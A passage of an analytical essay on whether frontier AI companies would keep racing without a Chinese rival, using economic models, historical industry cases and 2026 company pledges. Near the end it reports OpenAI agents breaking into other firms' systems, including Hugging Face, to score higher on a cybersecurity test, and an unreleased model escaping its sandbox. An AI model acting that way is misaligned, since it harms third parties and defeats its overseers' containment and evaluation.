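Chinese AI firms also have less money than their American rivals. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend an average of more than $160 billion each in 2026, though not all of that is for AI. Zhipu AI, one of the leading Chinese start-ups, has raised about $2 billion in total. A new Chinese national venture fund is larger, at $138 billion, but it is meant for a range of technologies and gives priority to robots and other physical uses of AI.

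China's official aims are different too. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and government offices, and are not trying to achieve AGI. The government's main AI strategy doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer, and its latest five-year plan says only that the country will "explore development paths" for general AI. The government also hasn't pooled the country's scarce chips in one large project, as a state determined to reach AGI first probably would.

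Official documents are imperfect evidence, since a government could hide its most ambitious plans. The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu say they want to build AGI, and Chan describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". China could also change course if it believed the United States was about to gain a decisive advantage. At present, however, the 2025 paper *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* seems right to give weight to a view it quotes, that the race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

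Chinese progress may also depend on American progress. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chan agrees with them, citing original Chinese research on making models cheaper to run, and says distillation can improve a model only so much.

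The difference affects what would happen if American companies slowed down. Suppose Chinese models are six months behind and American progress stops. If Chinese developers relied entirely on distillation, they would catch up after six months and then stop improving. If their own research could sustain half the present pace after they caught up, they would be three months ahead by the end of the year. Chan's evidence makes the second case more plausible than the first, but the pace their own research could sustain is unknown.

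Distillation also weakens the argument for beating China by moving faster. Each new American model gives Chinese developers a better model to learn from, so faster releases may not lengthen the American lead. Commercial pressure to release a model can therefore conflict with a national interest in keeping it away from China.

### What changes the decision to race?

Military contracts are too small to explain why companies race. In the earlier example of two firms whose customers mostly stay, each earns 10 with the old model and neither upgrades. A government reward for upgrading would have to exceed 3, or 30 percent of those earnings, to make each firm upgrade regardless of what the other did. The known Pentagon contracts would add only a few percent to the leading developers' earnings, even if they were pure profit. When customers switch readily, both firms upgrade without any reward.

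Permits, electricity and chip controls mainly affect how fast developers can build. On the rough figures above, losing federal help with permits and sharing chips with Chinese buyers would together set developers back three or four months. This one-time delay would be noticeable, but progress could continue at a similar rate afterward. Faster model releases and easier sales abroad might make up for part of the delay.

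Chinese competitors do affect the decision to race, but they would still be competing for customers if the two governments were on good terms.

Regulation could matter much more than any of these, because a law can forbid a profitable project. If fear of China stops Congress from limiting frontier development, the race depends on state rivalry even though private money pays for it. The executive order that Trump withdrew in May is good evidence that the China argument can weaken a rule. There is much less evidence that Congress would have stopped or capped development without that argument, and the companies have other arguments for light regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that Altman also defended lightly regulated AI as a benefit to small businesses.

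## What happened in other industries when firms competed without a state rival?

Few industries have developed an expensive technology without any help from governments. Integrated circuits and Moon landings both began during the Cold War, when the United States faced a state rival. They are still useful comparisons because the government later cut its spending or became a minor customer, which showed whether anyone else would pay. Supersonic airliners also relied on public money, though Britain and France, which built Concorde, were American allies. Private companies and their investors paid for most of the work on hard disk drives, long-distance fiber-optic networks and self-driving cars.

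The important questions in each case are who paid, whether customers would buy the next generation of the product, whether the innovators kept the profit, and what happened when funding fell.

### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit combines many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated the first one in 1958, and Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor soon designed a version that factories could mass-produce. Both companies knew that the military wanted smaller electronics. *Federal Policy and the Development of Semiconductors, Computer Hardware, and Computer Software* (Mowery, 2011) compares the prospect of large military orders to a prize, because Texas Instruments paid for its own research and the government bought the result only if it worked.

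Private customers were skeptical of integrated circuits at first. According to *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), IBM, the largest private buyer of semiconductors, decided not to use the circuits in its new 360 series of computers. The first big orders came from NASA, for the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft, and from the Air Force, for its Minuteman II nuclear missile. Slomovic's figures show how quickly other buyers followed. The last column is the difference between the first two amounts.

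| Year | Total shipments | Federal government | Government share | Other buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4 million | $4 million | 100% | none |
| 1963 | $16 million | $15 million | 94% | $1 million |
| 1964 | $41 million | $35 million | 85% | $6 million |
| 1965 | $79 million | $57 million | 72% | $22 million |
| 1966 | $148 million | $78 million | 53% | $70 million |
| 1967 | $228 million | $98 million | 43% | $130 million |
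| 1968 | $312 million | $115 million | 37% | $197 million |

The government shares for 1962 to 1964 are estimates, and all of them include NASA. Government purchases doubled between 1965 and 1968, but other buyers' purchases rose ninefold. By 1978 the government share was 10 percent.

Military orders helped create the commercial market by making circuits cheaper. Each time the industry's cumulative output of early semiconductor devices doubled, production costs fell by 20 to 30 percent. At 25 percent per doubling, a circuit that cost $50 to make would cost less than $3 after ten doublings. The Air Force was willing to pay the early price to save weight in a missile, while a maker of office computers could wait for prices to fall.

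Government spending on semiconductors of all kinds then fell by 36 percent, from $303 million in 1967 to $193 million in 1971. Total shipments rose by 37 percent over the same four years because private customers bought much more.

Eventually the Pentagon had trouble keeping up with commercial chipmakers. In 1979 it started a program to develop very fast chips for weapons, partly because commercial manufacturers had lost interest in its orders. The cost grew from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion, yet by 1988 only one type of aircraft was receiving the chips. Intel, which had refused to take part, was about to release a processor with more than a million transistors.

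Semiconductor technology spread beyond its inventors. To settle an antitrust case, AT&T agreed in 1956 to license its semiconductor patents cheaply to anyone. The military also wanted a second supplier for each part, so companies had to share designs. Mowery reports that new firms already accounted for 63 percent of semiconductor sales in 1959. Companies could still afford to keep improving their chips because each fall in price brought in new kinds of customers. In the condition sV + L > C, the captured share s was modest but the value V kept growing.

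The US government became involved again in the 1980s, as Japanese chipmakers gained market share. American companies asked for protection and got a trade agreement in 1986, followed by a research consortium that received $100 million a year in public money. Japan was an ally, so an end to the rivalry with China would not necessarily stop American AI developers from seeking or getting this kind of help.

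### Hard disk drives

The hard disk drive industry comes closest to a long technological race driven by commercial incentives alone. IBM introduced the first drive in 1956, and more than 220 companies have made them since. Between 1957 and 2015, the data that fits on a square inch of disk grew by an average of 41 percent a year, according to the Computer History Museum. Growth was about 50 percent a year until 1971, slowed to about 25 percent for the next two decades, and then rose to 60 percent.

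Hard disk makers earned very little money. Bohn (2000), in *The Low-Profit Trap in Hard Disk Drives*, explains that buyers saw the drives as interchangeable and felt no loyalty to any maker. When a company improved its product, competitors copied the improvement before the company had earned much from it. Bohn put the price of storage at about one cent per megabyte. In 1988 the average was $11.54, according to the trade publication StorageNewsletter. The number of manufacturers fell from 59 to 18 during the 1990s.

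By 2003, progress in hard disks had become so unprofitable that executives at an industry conference openly hoped it would slow down (Morgenstern, 2003, *Hard Disk Makers Hope for a Break*). Their companies were like the two firms in the earlier example that both upgrade and both end up poorer. Customers got vastly more storage for the same money. The industry's revenue was about $30 billion in 2014, hardly different from 1996, according to the Computer History Museum's *1996*.

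Economists have used the disk drive industry to test theories of racing. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more, much as AI developers have improved most in the categories where they were furthest behind. Igami (2011), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, studied the switch from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives. Established manufacturers switched later than newcomers, even though switching cost them less. Their reluctance to replace their own products, known as Arrow's replacement effect, explained at least 51 percent of the delay. This reluctance couldn't stop the new drives, because newcomers had no old sales to protect.

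In *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics*, Igami and Uetake (2020) studied the hard disk drive industry as it shrank from a dozen manufacturers to three. In a 2016 draft, they estimated that a firm's incentive to innovate rises steeply as the number of firms goes from one to three. Beyond three, the effect of another competitor is smaller and sometimes negative. If AI is similar, losing one of the three leading developers would weaken the race much more than losing a sixth or seventh.

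Disk drives kept improving in the 1980s even after investors abandoned the industry. William Sahlman and Howard Stevenson of Harvard Business School described how venture capitalists backed dozens of nearly identical drive makers early in the decade. The combined stock market value of twelve of these companies fell from $5.4 billion in mid-1983 to $1.4 billion at the end of 1984. Storage density kept rising through the decade because established companies still sold drives and computer makers still wanted more capacity.

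Density eventually stalled. Tom's Hardware's *High-capacity HDD roadmap* describes how Seagate, one of the three remaining manufacturers, spent years promising drives that heat the disk with a laser to pack data more tightly. These drives were difficult to make reliably, and volume production began only in 2024. In the meantime, Tom's Hardware reported, density stayed at around 1.1 terabits per square inch for several years. The companies had strong commercial reasons to go faster, but a hard engineering problem slowed them down. All three now plan drives of about 100 terabytes for around 2030, mainly for data centers.

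### Moon landings and supersonic airliners

President Kennedy proposed the Apollo program in 1961 as a way to beat the Soviet Union. It cost the United States about $26 billion and landed six crews on the Moon between 1969 and 1972. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at 4.4 percent in 1966, three years before the first landing, and had fallen below 1 percent by 1975. NASA canceled the last three planned landings, and nobody traveled to the Moon again for more than fifty years.

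NASA's contractors knew how to build the spacecraft, but they had no other customer for a trip to the Moon. Communications satellites used some of the same technology, but their business kept growing after Apollo ended because people were willing to pay for the telephone calls they carried. The first commercial one had begun carrying calls across the Atlantic in 1965.

Apollo also suggests that state rivalry can be an unreliable source of money. Congress began to cut the program's budget while the Soviet Union was still trying to reach the Moon, as the Vietnam War and social programs competed for the same funds.

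Supersonic airliners had potential customers, but not enough. Britain and France agreed in 1962 to build Concorde, and the American government responded by agreeing to pay most of the cost of developing a larger, faster aircraft, which Boeing would build. Airlines reserved more than 100 of the Boeing aircraft. In March 1971 Congress ended the funding, despite warnings that America would lose its lead in aviation. Boeing stopped work rather than pay for the remaining development itself, evidently because it didn't expect sales to cover the cost.

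Britain and France continued with Concorde, which entered service in 1976. It crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours but carried only about 100 passengers and burned several times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747. The United States had banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, and only the British and French national airlines flew it regularly, with seven aircraft each.

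British Airways later earned an operating profit on its Concordes, but taxpayers had paid for the development and the airline had paid little for the aircraft. Fares covered the cost of flying an existing Concorde but fell far short of the cost of developing a new one (C in the condition for investment). Concorde retired in 2003 without a successor. Several start-ups have since tried to build one with private money, but none has yet carried a paying passenger.

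Concorde is the more worrying precedent for AI developers. It worked as designed, and some people loved it, but most travelers preferred a cheaper seat on a slower plane. New frontier models could likewise lose most customers to older, cheaper models if those become good enough for most work and the next generation costs much more to build.

### Fiber-optic networks

Telecom companies spent heavily on fiber-optic cable in the late 1990s, using money from shareholders and lenders. According to Narayanan and Kapur, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Companies justified the construction with claims that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was roughly doubling each year, a rate that would produce 128-fold growth in seven years.

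Prices collapsed, and telecom companies lost about $2 trillion in market value. WorldCom and Global Crossing, two of the largest network owners, went bankrupt in 2002. New owners bought their cables for a fraction of the original cost. Most of the profit went to companies that used the networks, such as Google and later Netflix. Narayanan and Kapur think this is what usually happens to companies that build infrastructure, although they acknowledge that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar puts more of the blame on regulation.

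The telecom crash hurt research. Network owners had little reason to order faster equipment when so much fiber lay unused, and the equipment makers Lucent and Nortel each cut well over half their staff. The technology kept improving, but the companies that had led its development never recovered.

An AI crash would leave less behind than the telecom crash did. A fiber-optic cable can work for decades, and its owner can increase its capacity by replacing the equipment at each end. AI chips and models lose their value much sooner. The buildings, power connections and research methods would last, but a buyer of a bankrupt developer's models would have to start improving them at once.

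### Self-driving cars

Google began work on self-driving cars in 2009. Several of its first engineers had competed in driverless-vehicle races run by the Pentagon's research agency, but funding soon came mainly from private sources. Uber, Apple, Ford, Volkswagen and General Motors (GM) followed with large programs.

All five later ended their original programs to develop a robotaxi or a driverless car of this kind. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Apple canceled its car in 2024. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi service of its subsidiary Cruise, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Cruise had lost its permit in California after one of its cars dragged an injured pedestrian.

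Google's project, now called Waymo, kept going. It opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September 2026, bringing the total to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In California alone, it provided about 357,000 rides a week that month, 50 percent more than a year earlier. Amazon's Zoox and Tesla have also started services.

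Waymo is still losing money seventeen years after the project began. Investors have valued it at $126 billion, but the Alphabet division that includes it lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Hong 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Other Alphabet projects account for some of that loss, which Alphabet's main businesses can easily cover.

Demand may also be growing more slowly than Waymo's fleet. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that the cars drove 18 percent more miles in California in the third quarter than in the second, but gave 3 percent fewer rides. They carried no passenger for nearly 48 percent of those miles. Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than it gained customers, but also that it may have been preparing to serve new areas or recovering from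 a pause in freeway service.

A company could leave this race without losing much existing business. GM's car sales did not depend on Cruise, so L, the loss from standing still, was small, and the main reason to continue was profit that might arrive many years later. By contrast, if OpenAI stopped improving its models, it would start losing ChatGPT's subscribers, who already provide most of its revenue. OpenAI therefore has more to lose by quitting than GM did, provided it can find the money to continue.

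### How AI compares

The table puts the six cases beside AI.

| Case | Who paid at first | Would customers buy the next generation? | Did innovators keep the profit? | What happened when funding fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated circuits | Companies for research, government for early products | Yes | In part, as designs spread quickly | Private buyers more than made up for it |
| Hard disk drives | Companies and investors | Yes | Very little | Many firms failed, density kept rising |
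| Moon landings | Government | No private market | Contractors did, but only while NASA paid | Flights stopped |
| Supersonic airliners | Governments | Too few airlines | No | Boeing quit, Concorde had no successor |
| Fiber-optic networks | Investors and lenders | Yes, but far less than builders expected | No, users of the networks did | Owners went bankrupt, the cables stayed in use |
| Self-driving cars | Technology companies, carmakers and investors | Yes, in some cities | Not yet | Several firms quit, richer ones continued |
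| Frontier AI | Technology companies and investors | Yes, so far | Anthropic has begun to, OpenAI has not | No lasting fall yet |

The AI industry most resembles the hard disk drive industry. In both, competitors copy improvements quickly, many customers can switch suppliers easily, and products soon become obsolete. Igami and Uetake note that new technology made a drive maker's equipment obsolete within a few quarters. Disk drives are therefore good evidence that companies can keep racing for decades even when they capture little of the value they create.

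Like integrated circuits by the 1970s, AI already has a large commercial market. Known Pentagon contracts make up a much smaller share of AI developers' revenue than government orders did of circuit sales in 1978. AI has much less in common with Apollo, which had no customers to support it if government funding ended.

These comparisons can suggest explanations but not establish them. The two technologies that declined, Moon landings and supersonic airliners, both relied on governments and lacked private customers, so they don't show which weakness was decisive. Integrated circuits help a little, because the government was their main early customer too, and they thrived after it became a minor one. But six cases are too few to separate four influences, especially when we already know how each one turned out. The balance could easily change if the list included nuclear power, another technology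 that struggled to attract private money, or mobile phones, another that never lacked it. Such lists also rarely include technologies that failed before anyone spent much on them.

AI also differs from disk drives in cost. The drive industry's revenue stayed near $30 billion for almost two decades, with low profits, so its research budgets can't have grown very much. Its engineers still found ways to increase density. AI developers have relied on enormous increases in spending. Disk drives therefore support the view that AI would keep improving on commercial incentives alone, but they provide little evidence about whether it could keep improving at its present speed.

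Recursive self-improvement, which might reduce the need for such large budgets, has only a partial precedent. By the 1980s chip designers needed computer-aided design systems, so better chips helped produce better chips, but people still did the research. If AI systems take over most of that work, firms that fall behind may lose one way of catching up. New disk drive makers could hire engineers from established ones, as Bohn notes, but an AI developer has no similar way to get a model that its rival keeps for internal use.

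## Without a state rival, would the firms agree to slow down?

The heads of AI companies have discussed arranging a slowdown, whereas disk drive executives could only hope for one in their industry. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that a somewhat slower pace would help society get the transition right, but that it would take coordination. Amodei said he would also like more time, but couldn't slow down because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He said that if the United States stopped selling chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out.

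Few executives have predicted so directly what would happen without a state rival. But Amodei was arguing for export controls at the time, which would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and he left out OpenAI, Meta and xAI. In another interview in Davos, Hassabis set a condition that is much harder to meet, saying he thought he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it.

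### Why profit-seeking firms might want restraint

If AI could cause a catastrophe, a firm's progress endangers the firm itself, not only its rivals as in the race models described earlier. A disaster that destroyed the industry, or led governments to ban it, would end every developer's profits. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion believes that another year of racing carries a 3 percent chance of such a disaster. Its expected loss is $45 billion, a little more than Anthropic's recent annual spending on compute. A company could therefore want to slow down even if it cared only about its shareholders.

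A firm that slows down removes only the danger that its own work creates. In an invented example, two firms are each worth 100, and a new technology is worth 40 to whichever builds it first. If only one firm tries to build it, there is a 20 percent chance of a disaster that destroys both. If both try, the chance is 30 percent, and each is equally likely to build it first. The table shows each firm's expected worth.

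| | Value of each firm |
|---|---|
| Neither races | 100 |
| Only one races | 112 for the racer, 80 for the other |
| Both race | 84 |

A firm does better by racing whether its rival holds back (112 instead of 100) or races (84 instead of 80). So both race, although the race has a negative expected value for each. Staying out would not protect a firm from a disaster caused by its rival.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that choose once and for all how much safety to give up for speed. It finds that dividing an industry's resources among more firms shifts those firms toward speed, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026). One reason is that a monopolist owns all the industry value it puts at risk when it raises the chance of disaster, while one of five equal firms owns only a fifth of that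 value but can still win the whole prize.

Ending state rivalry would not by itself reduce the number of firms. The stronger thought experiment also removes the Chinese developers, which would leave fewer firms and, on this reasoning, make restraint somewhat easier.

### When racing and restraint are both stable

Firms that can watch each other and change speed have more options than firms that choose once. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two such firms would hold back without any government telling them to. Each firm chooses a speed between zero and a maximum at every moment. If its own capability is A and its rival's is B, it earns profit at the rate

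exp(aA − bB),

where a is larger than b and both are positive. A firm's own progress raises its profit at the rate a, and its rival's progress lowers it at the rate b. If the two advance together, both firms' profits grow at the rate a − b.

Safety improves at a fixed fraction g of the maximum speed, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the better of the two models stays at or below the level that current safety methods can handle. Once it goes above that level, a disaster may come at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. Pacing means advancing only as fast as safety does.

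The simplest case has a constant yearly hazard λ whenever capability is ahead of safety. Let r be the discount rate. Starting level with each other and with safety, the firms' future profits are worth the following multiples of their current yearly profit:

- 1 / (r − g(a − b)) if both pace forever
- 1 / (r − (a − b) + λ) if both race forever

Pacing is worth more than racing when the annual hazard, λ, exceeds (1 − g)(a − b). If a − b is 0.04 and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5), both firms prefer pacing once the hazard is above 2 percent. With a discount rate of 10 percent, pacing is worth 12.5 times current profit, while racing is worth 14.3 times current profit at a hazard of 1 percent and 11.1 times at 3 percent.

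At a hazard of 3 percent, then, both firms would rather pace, and in this model pacing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it. But racing may be an equilibrium too. Each unit of capability that the firms add by racing exposes them to a cumulative hazard of λ/(1 − g). Giving up that unit together costs each firm a − b in profit growth, because its rival also gives it up. Giving it up alone costs a. A firm that expects its rival to keep racing therefore has no reason to slow down until the hazard is above (1 − g)a. This produces three regions:

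| Yearly hazard | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(a − b) | Racing, and the firms never settle into pacing |
| From (1 − g)(a − b) to (1 − g)a | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)a | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do, as in the version of the two-firm upgrade example where each firm upgrades only because it thinks its rival will. Fudenberg and Koh describe two ways pacing could hold. If one firm gets ahead, it could wait for the other to catch up, after which both keep to the speed of safety. Alternatively, each firm could threaten to race forever if the other ever breaks the pattern.

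The middle region is (1 − g)b wide, so it widens as business stealing increases. For AI it may be very wide. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a leading developer that stopped releasing models would lose about 87 percent of its market share in a year. If profit falls in proportion to market share, a is about 2.04. If a − b stays at 0.04, both firms would still prefer pacing whenever the hazard exceeded 2 percent a year, but racing would remain an equilibrium up to a hazard of 102 percent a year, which is equivalent to a 64 percent chance of disaster within twelve months.

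This calculation is rough because it uses a number from a different model, and doubling a − b would double the hazard at which firms start to prefer pacing. Still, it shows how two companies could keep racing for years even though both sincerely want to slow down.

The firms would also wait only so long for safety to catch up. If capability is already well ahead, they have to stop completely and wait, with no growth while the danger continues. At a hazard of 3 percent and a discount rate of 10 percent, two tied firms would both prefer to race if catching up would take more than about 2.6 years.

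Two of the model's assumptions probably make restraint look harder than it is. It assumes that development costs nothing, so firms save no money by slowing down, and that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. On the other hand, real companies don't know where the safe level is or how fast it is rising. If Amodei and Altman disagreed about either, each could accuse the other of racing while believing that he was keeping to a safe pace himself.

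### Secret progress

Slowing down together depends on each firm noticing when the other speeds up, but AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh model this with a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. In their model, a firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that lasts even after its rival finds out and starts racing too.

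In the middle region, pacing is not an equilibrium if the delay is too long, even though the firms all prefer it. The next table applies the formula to two sets of numbers, both with a discount rate of 10 percent and safety advancing at half of full speed.

| | Weak business stealing (a = 0.10, b = 0.06) | Strong business stealing (a = 2.04, b = 2.00) |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms prefer pacing above a hazard of | 2% | 2% |
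| Racing stays an equilibrium up to a hazard of | 5% | 102% |
| Longest delay that pacing survives at a 3% hazard | 4.8 years | 6 weeks |
| Longest delay that pacing survives at a 20% hazard | Any | 16 months |

When customers switch quickly to a better model, even a short secret lead is so valuable that firms would agree to slow down only if they perceived a high danger or had very good information about each other. Anthropic had an internal model in August 2026 that it still had not released in early December. That much secrecy would destroy an agreement at a hazard of 3 percent but not at 20 percent.

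Outside inspectors could shorten the delay before rivals learn of a firm's new model. Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators, people from an organization such as METR who work inside a company and can see its unreleased models. If rivals found out about a model as soon as it existed, a firm would gain very little by secretly racing ahead.

### Three labs and a common rule

Gan tries to quantify the effect of competition. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among serving customers, safety research and capability research. At full speed, a lab devotes half its compute to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Labs compete for a commercial prize that tends to go to whichever arrives first, and a catastrophe at any lab destroys every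 lab's prospects.

Three racing labs complete the period in 18 months. A common rule, which sets one research share for all three to maximize their combined payoff, lengthens it to 69 months. The probability of catastrophe is 75 percent in the race and 4.1 percent under the rule.

These numbers are scenario inputs and the results that follow from them, and Gan says they are "not estimates". The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Gan also repeats the calculation with a full-speed probability of 25 percent.

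The labs go faster than the rule would allow for two reasons. They are competing for the prize, and each lab counts only its own share of the damage its speed might do, which Gan calls the hazard externality. How much of the extra speed each reason explains depends on which one Gan removes first.

| Full-speed catastrophe probability | Share of the gap closed by removing the contest first | Contest's share, averaged over both orders |
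|---|---|---|
| 75% | Over 90% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 44% |

None of the racers in this model is a government, so commercial rivalry alone keeps them at full speed, but Gan partly builds this result in. Gan assumes that racing labs devote half of their compute to research, then sets the strength of the contest at whatever value makes them do so. At that speed, one more month of delay would cut the cumulative hazard by 0.083. Labs that discounted the future and counted only their own share of the hazard would accept that delay for any reduction above 0.0075, so something else must explain why they don't. The contest is the only explanation left in the model, but a real company might keep racing because of its founder's convictions or a belief that the danger is much smaller.

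The common rule is also far stricter than the word "pacing" suggests. Compute keeps doubling every six months in the model, so a lab that halves its research share only lengthens its takeoff from 18 months to 22.1. By Gan's formula, a 69-month takeoff requires a research share of about 0.06 percent of compute. Amodei says that pacing does not mean halting model training, but a rule this strict would come close to halting it.

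A single lab that adopts the coordinated research share reduces risk much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. Each lab also races harder when there are more labs. If every lab put a quarter of its compute into safety research but kept racing, the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

Converting Gan's probabilities into yearly rates allows a rough comparison of the two models. A 75 percent chance over 18 months is an average hazard of about 92 percent a year, and a 25 percent chance is about 19 percent a year. With strong business stealing, both rates fall in the middle region of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where the firms could settle into either racing or pacing. A company that put the risk at 1 percent a year would prefer to race, so the outcome depends heavily on how large the firms' leaders believe the risk is.

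### What the companies promised in 2026

Calls for restraint multiplied after a security failure at OpenAI in July. A group of its AI agents broke into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. That month 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier, and by September the number had reached 1,386 (Constantin, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace AI development. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration of AI research to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

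Statements by the companies followed, and most of them propose much more than they promise.

| Who and when | What they committed to | What they only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Nothing | A pause, if other leading developers in several countries stop on the same terms |
| Employees, July | Nothing that binds their employers | An international effort to develop tools for pacing |
| Anthropic, September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Limits agreed within democratic countries, then worldwide coordination |
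| Six companies, September 29 | Safety controls, audits and board oversight | No limit on speed |
| Anthropic, November | First steps toward following its proposed rules | A law that includes speed limits |
| OpenAI, November 30 | Not to build superintelligence at the price of human control | Shared limits on capability |
| Anthropic, December 4 | Nothing new, but it published internal data | Joint work on a measure for pacing |

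Amodei made the clearest commitment in his first essay, where he said Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, whether or not its competitors did the same. By November, according to Amodei, the company had begun working with them. The access does not slow Anthropic down, but it could make a later agreement enforceable, because the evaluators would see models that rivals can't see.

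The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the only one of these documents that several companies signed together. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and has no penalties. Gan finds that it would not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before from speeding up. But better audits could make development safer at any given speed.

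OpenAI's proposal of November 30 goes further. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want the labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Constantin points out that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules.

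The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had published the company's perplexity scores on November 22. Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), offering to collaborate and publishing Anthropic's own scores. He also warned that perplexity would make a weak limit because it reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the second, in which it learns to write code or solve science problems. Labs could respect the limit and put more effort into the second stage.

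Compute would also be a poor measure of speed. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. California's law on frontier models uses that number as its threshold. Companies can't keep an agreement about speed unless they agree on how to measure it, and they would face this problem with or without China as a rival.

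### How much of the hesitation is about China?

State rivalry is only one of the companies' reasons for not stopping. Amodei says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes it can be built safely. Only the first reason depends on a state rival. Without one, he would presumably still oppose a halt and continue to support a slower pace.

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's condition in June for stopping was that several well-funded developers close to the frontier, in more than one country, stop on the same terms. This condition would still apply without a state rival, because a foreign competitor could take Anthropic's customers even if that competitor's government was friendly. But it would be easier to meet, because two governments that no longer feared each other could enforce the same limit on their own companies and let inspectors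 check compliance.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman describe competition from a commercial, a national and a human perspective. They credit commercial competition with driving progress, giving people choice and preventing a concentration of power. People who value competition for those reasons would not want to end it just because the national motive had gone.

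Amodei also argues that the United States has enough of an advantage, and enough other ways to restrain China, to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. If they are right, fear of China doesn't prevent American companies from slowing down a little now. The companies' failure to agree on any limit by December then needs another explanation, such as commercial rivalry, antitrust law or too little time.

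### Has anyone slowed down?

OpenAI says it has slowed down. According to Axios, Altman said in July that the Hugging Face breach had forced the company to pause its model training. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated testing environment. OpenAI itself says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". These may be separate pauses or one long interruption.

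OpenAI, a leading developer, stopped some of its most valuable work without waiting for its rivals, which a simple prisoner's dilemma does not predict. But it had self-interested reasons to stop. Its agents had attacked other companies, so carrying on could have brought lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, reports that the company stopped for two reasons, security and alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend).

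OpenAI was also short of compute. Demand for its Astra model was so high in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company short of compute loses less by pausing because it can use the chips this frees to serve paying customers.

Altman still wanted other firms to slow down too. He told employees in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors, but no joint pause followed. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) describes the company's position. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that he backed Amodei's plan for pacing a few days after he spoke to employees, acknowledging that it would require a sacrifice but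 saying the sacrifice would be worth making.

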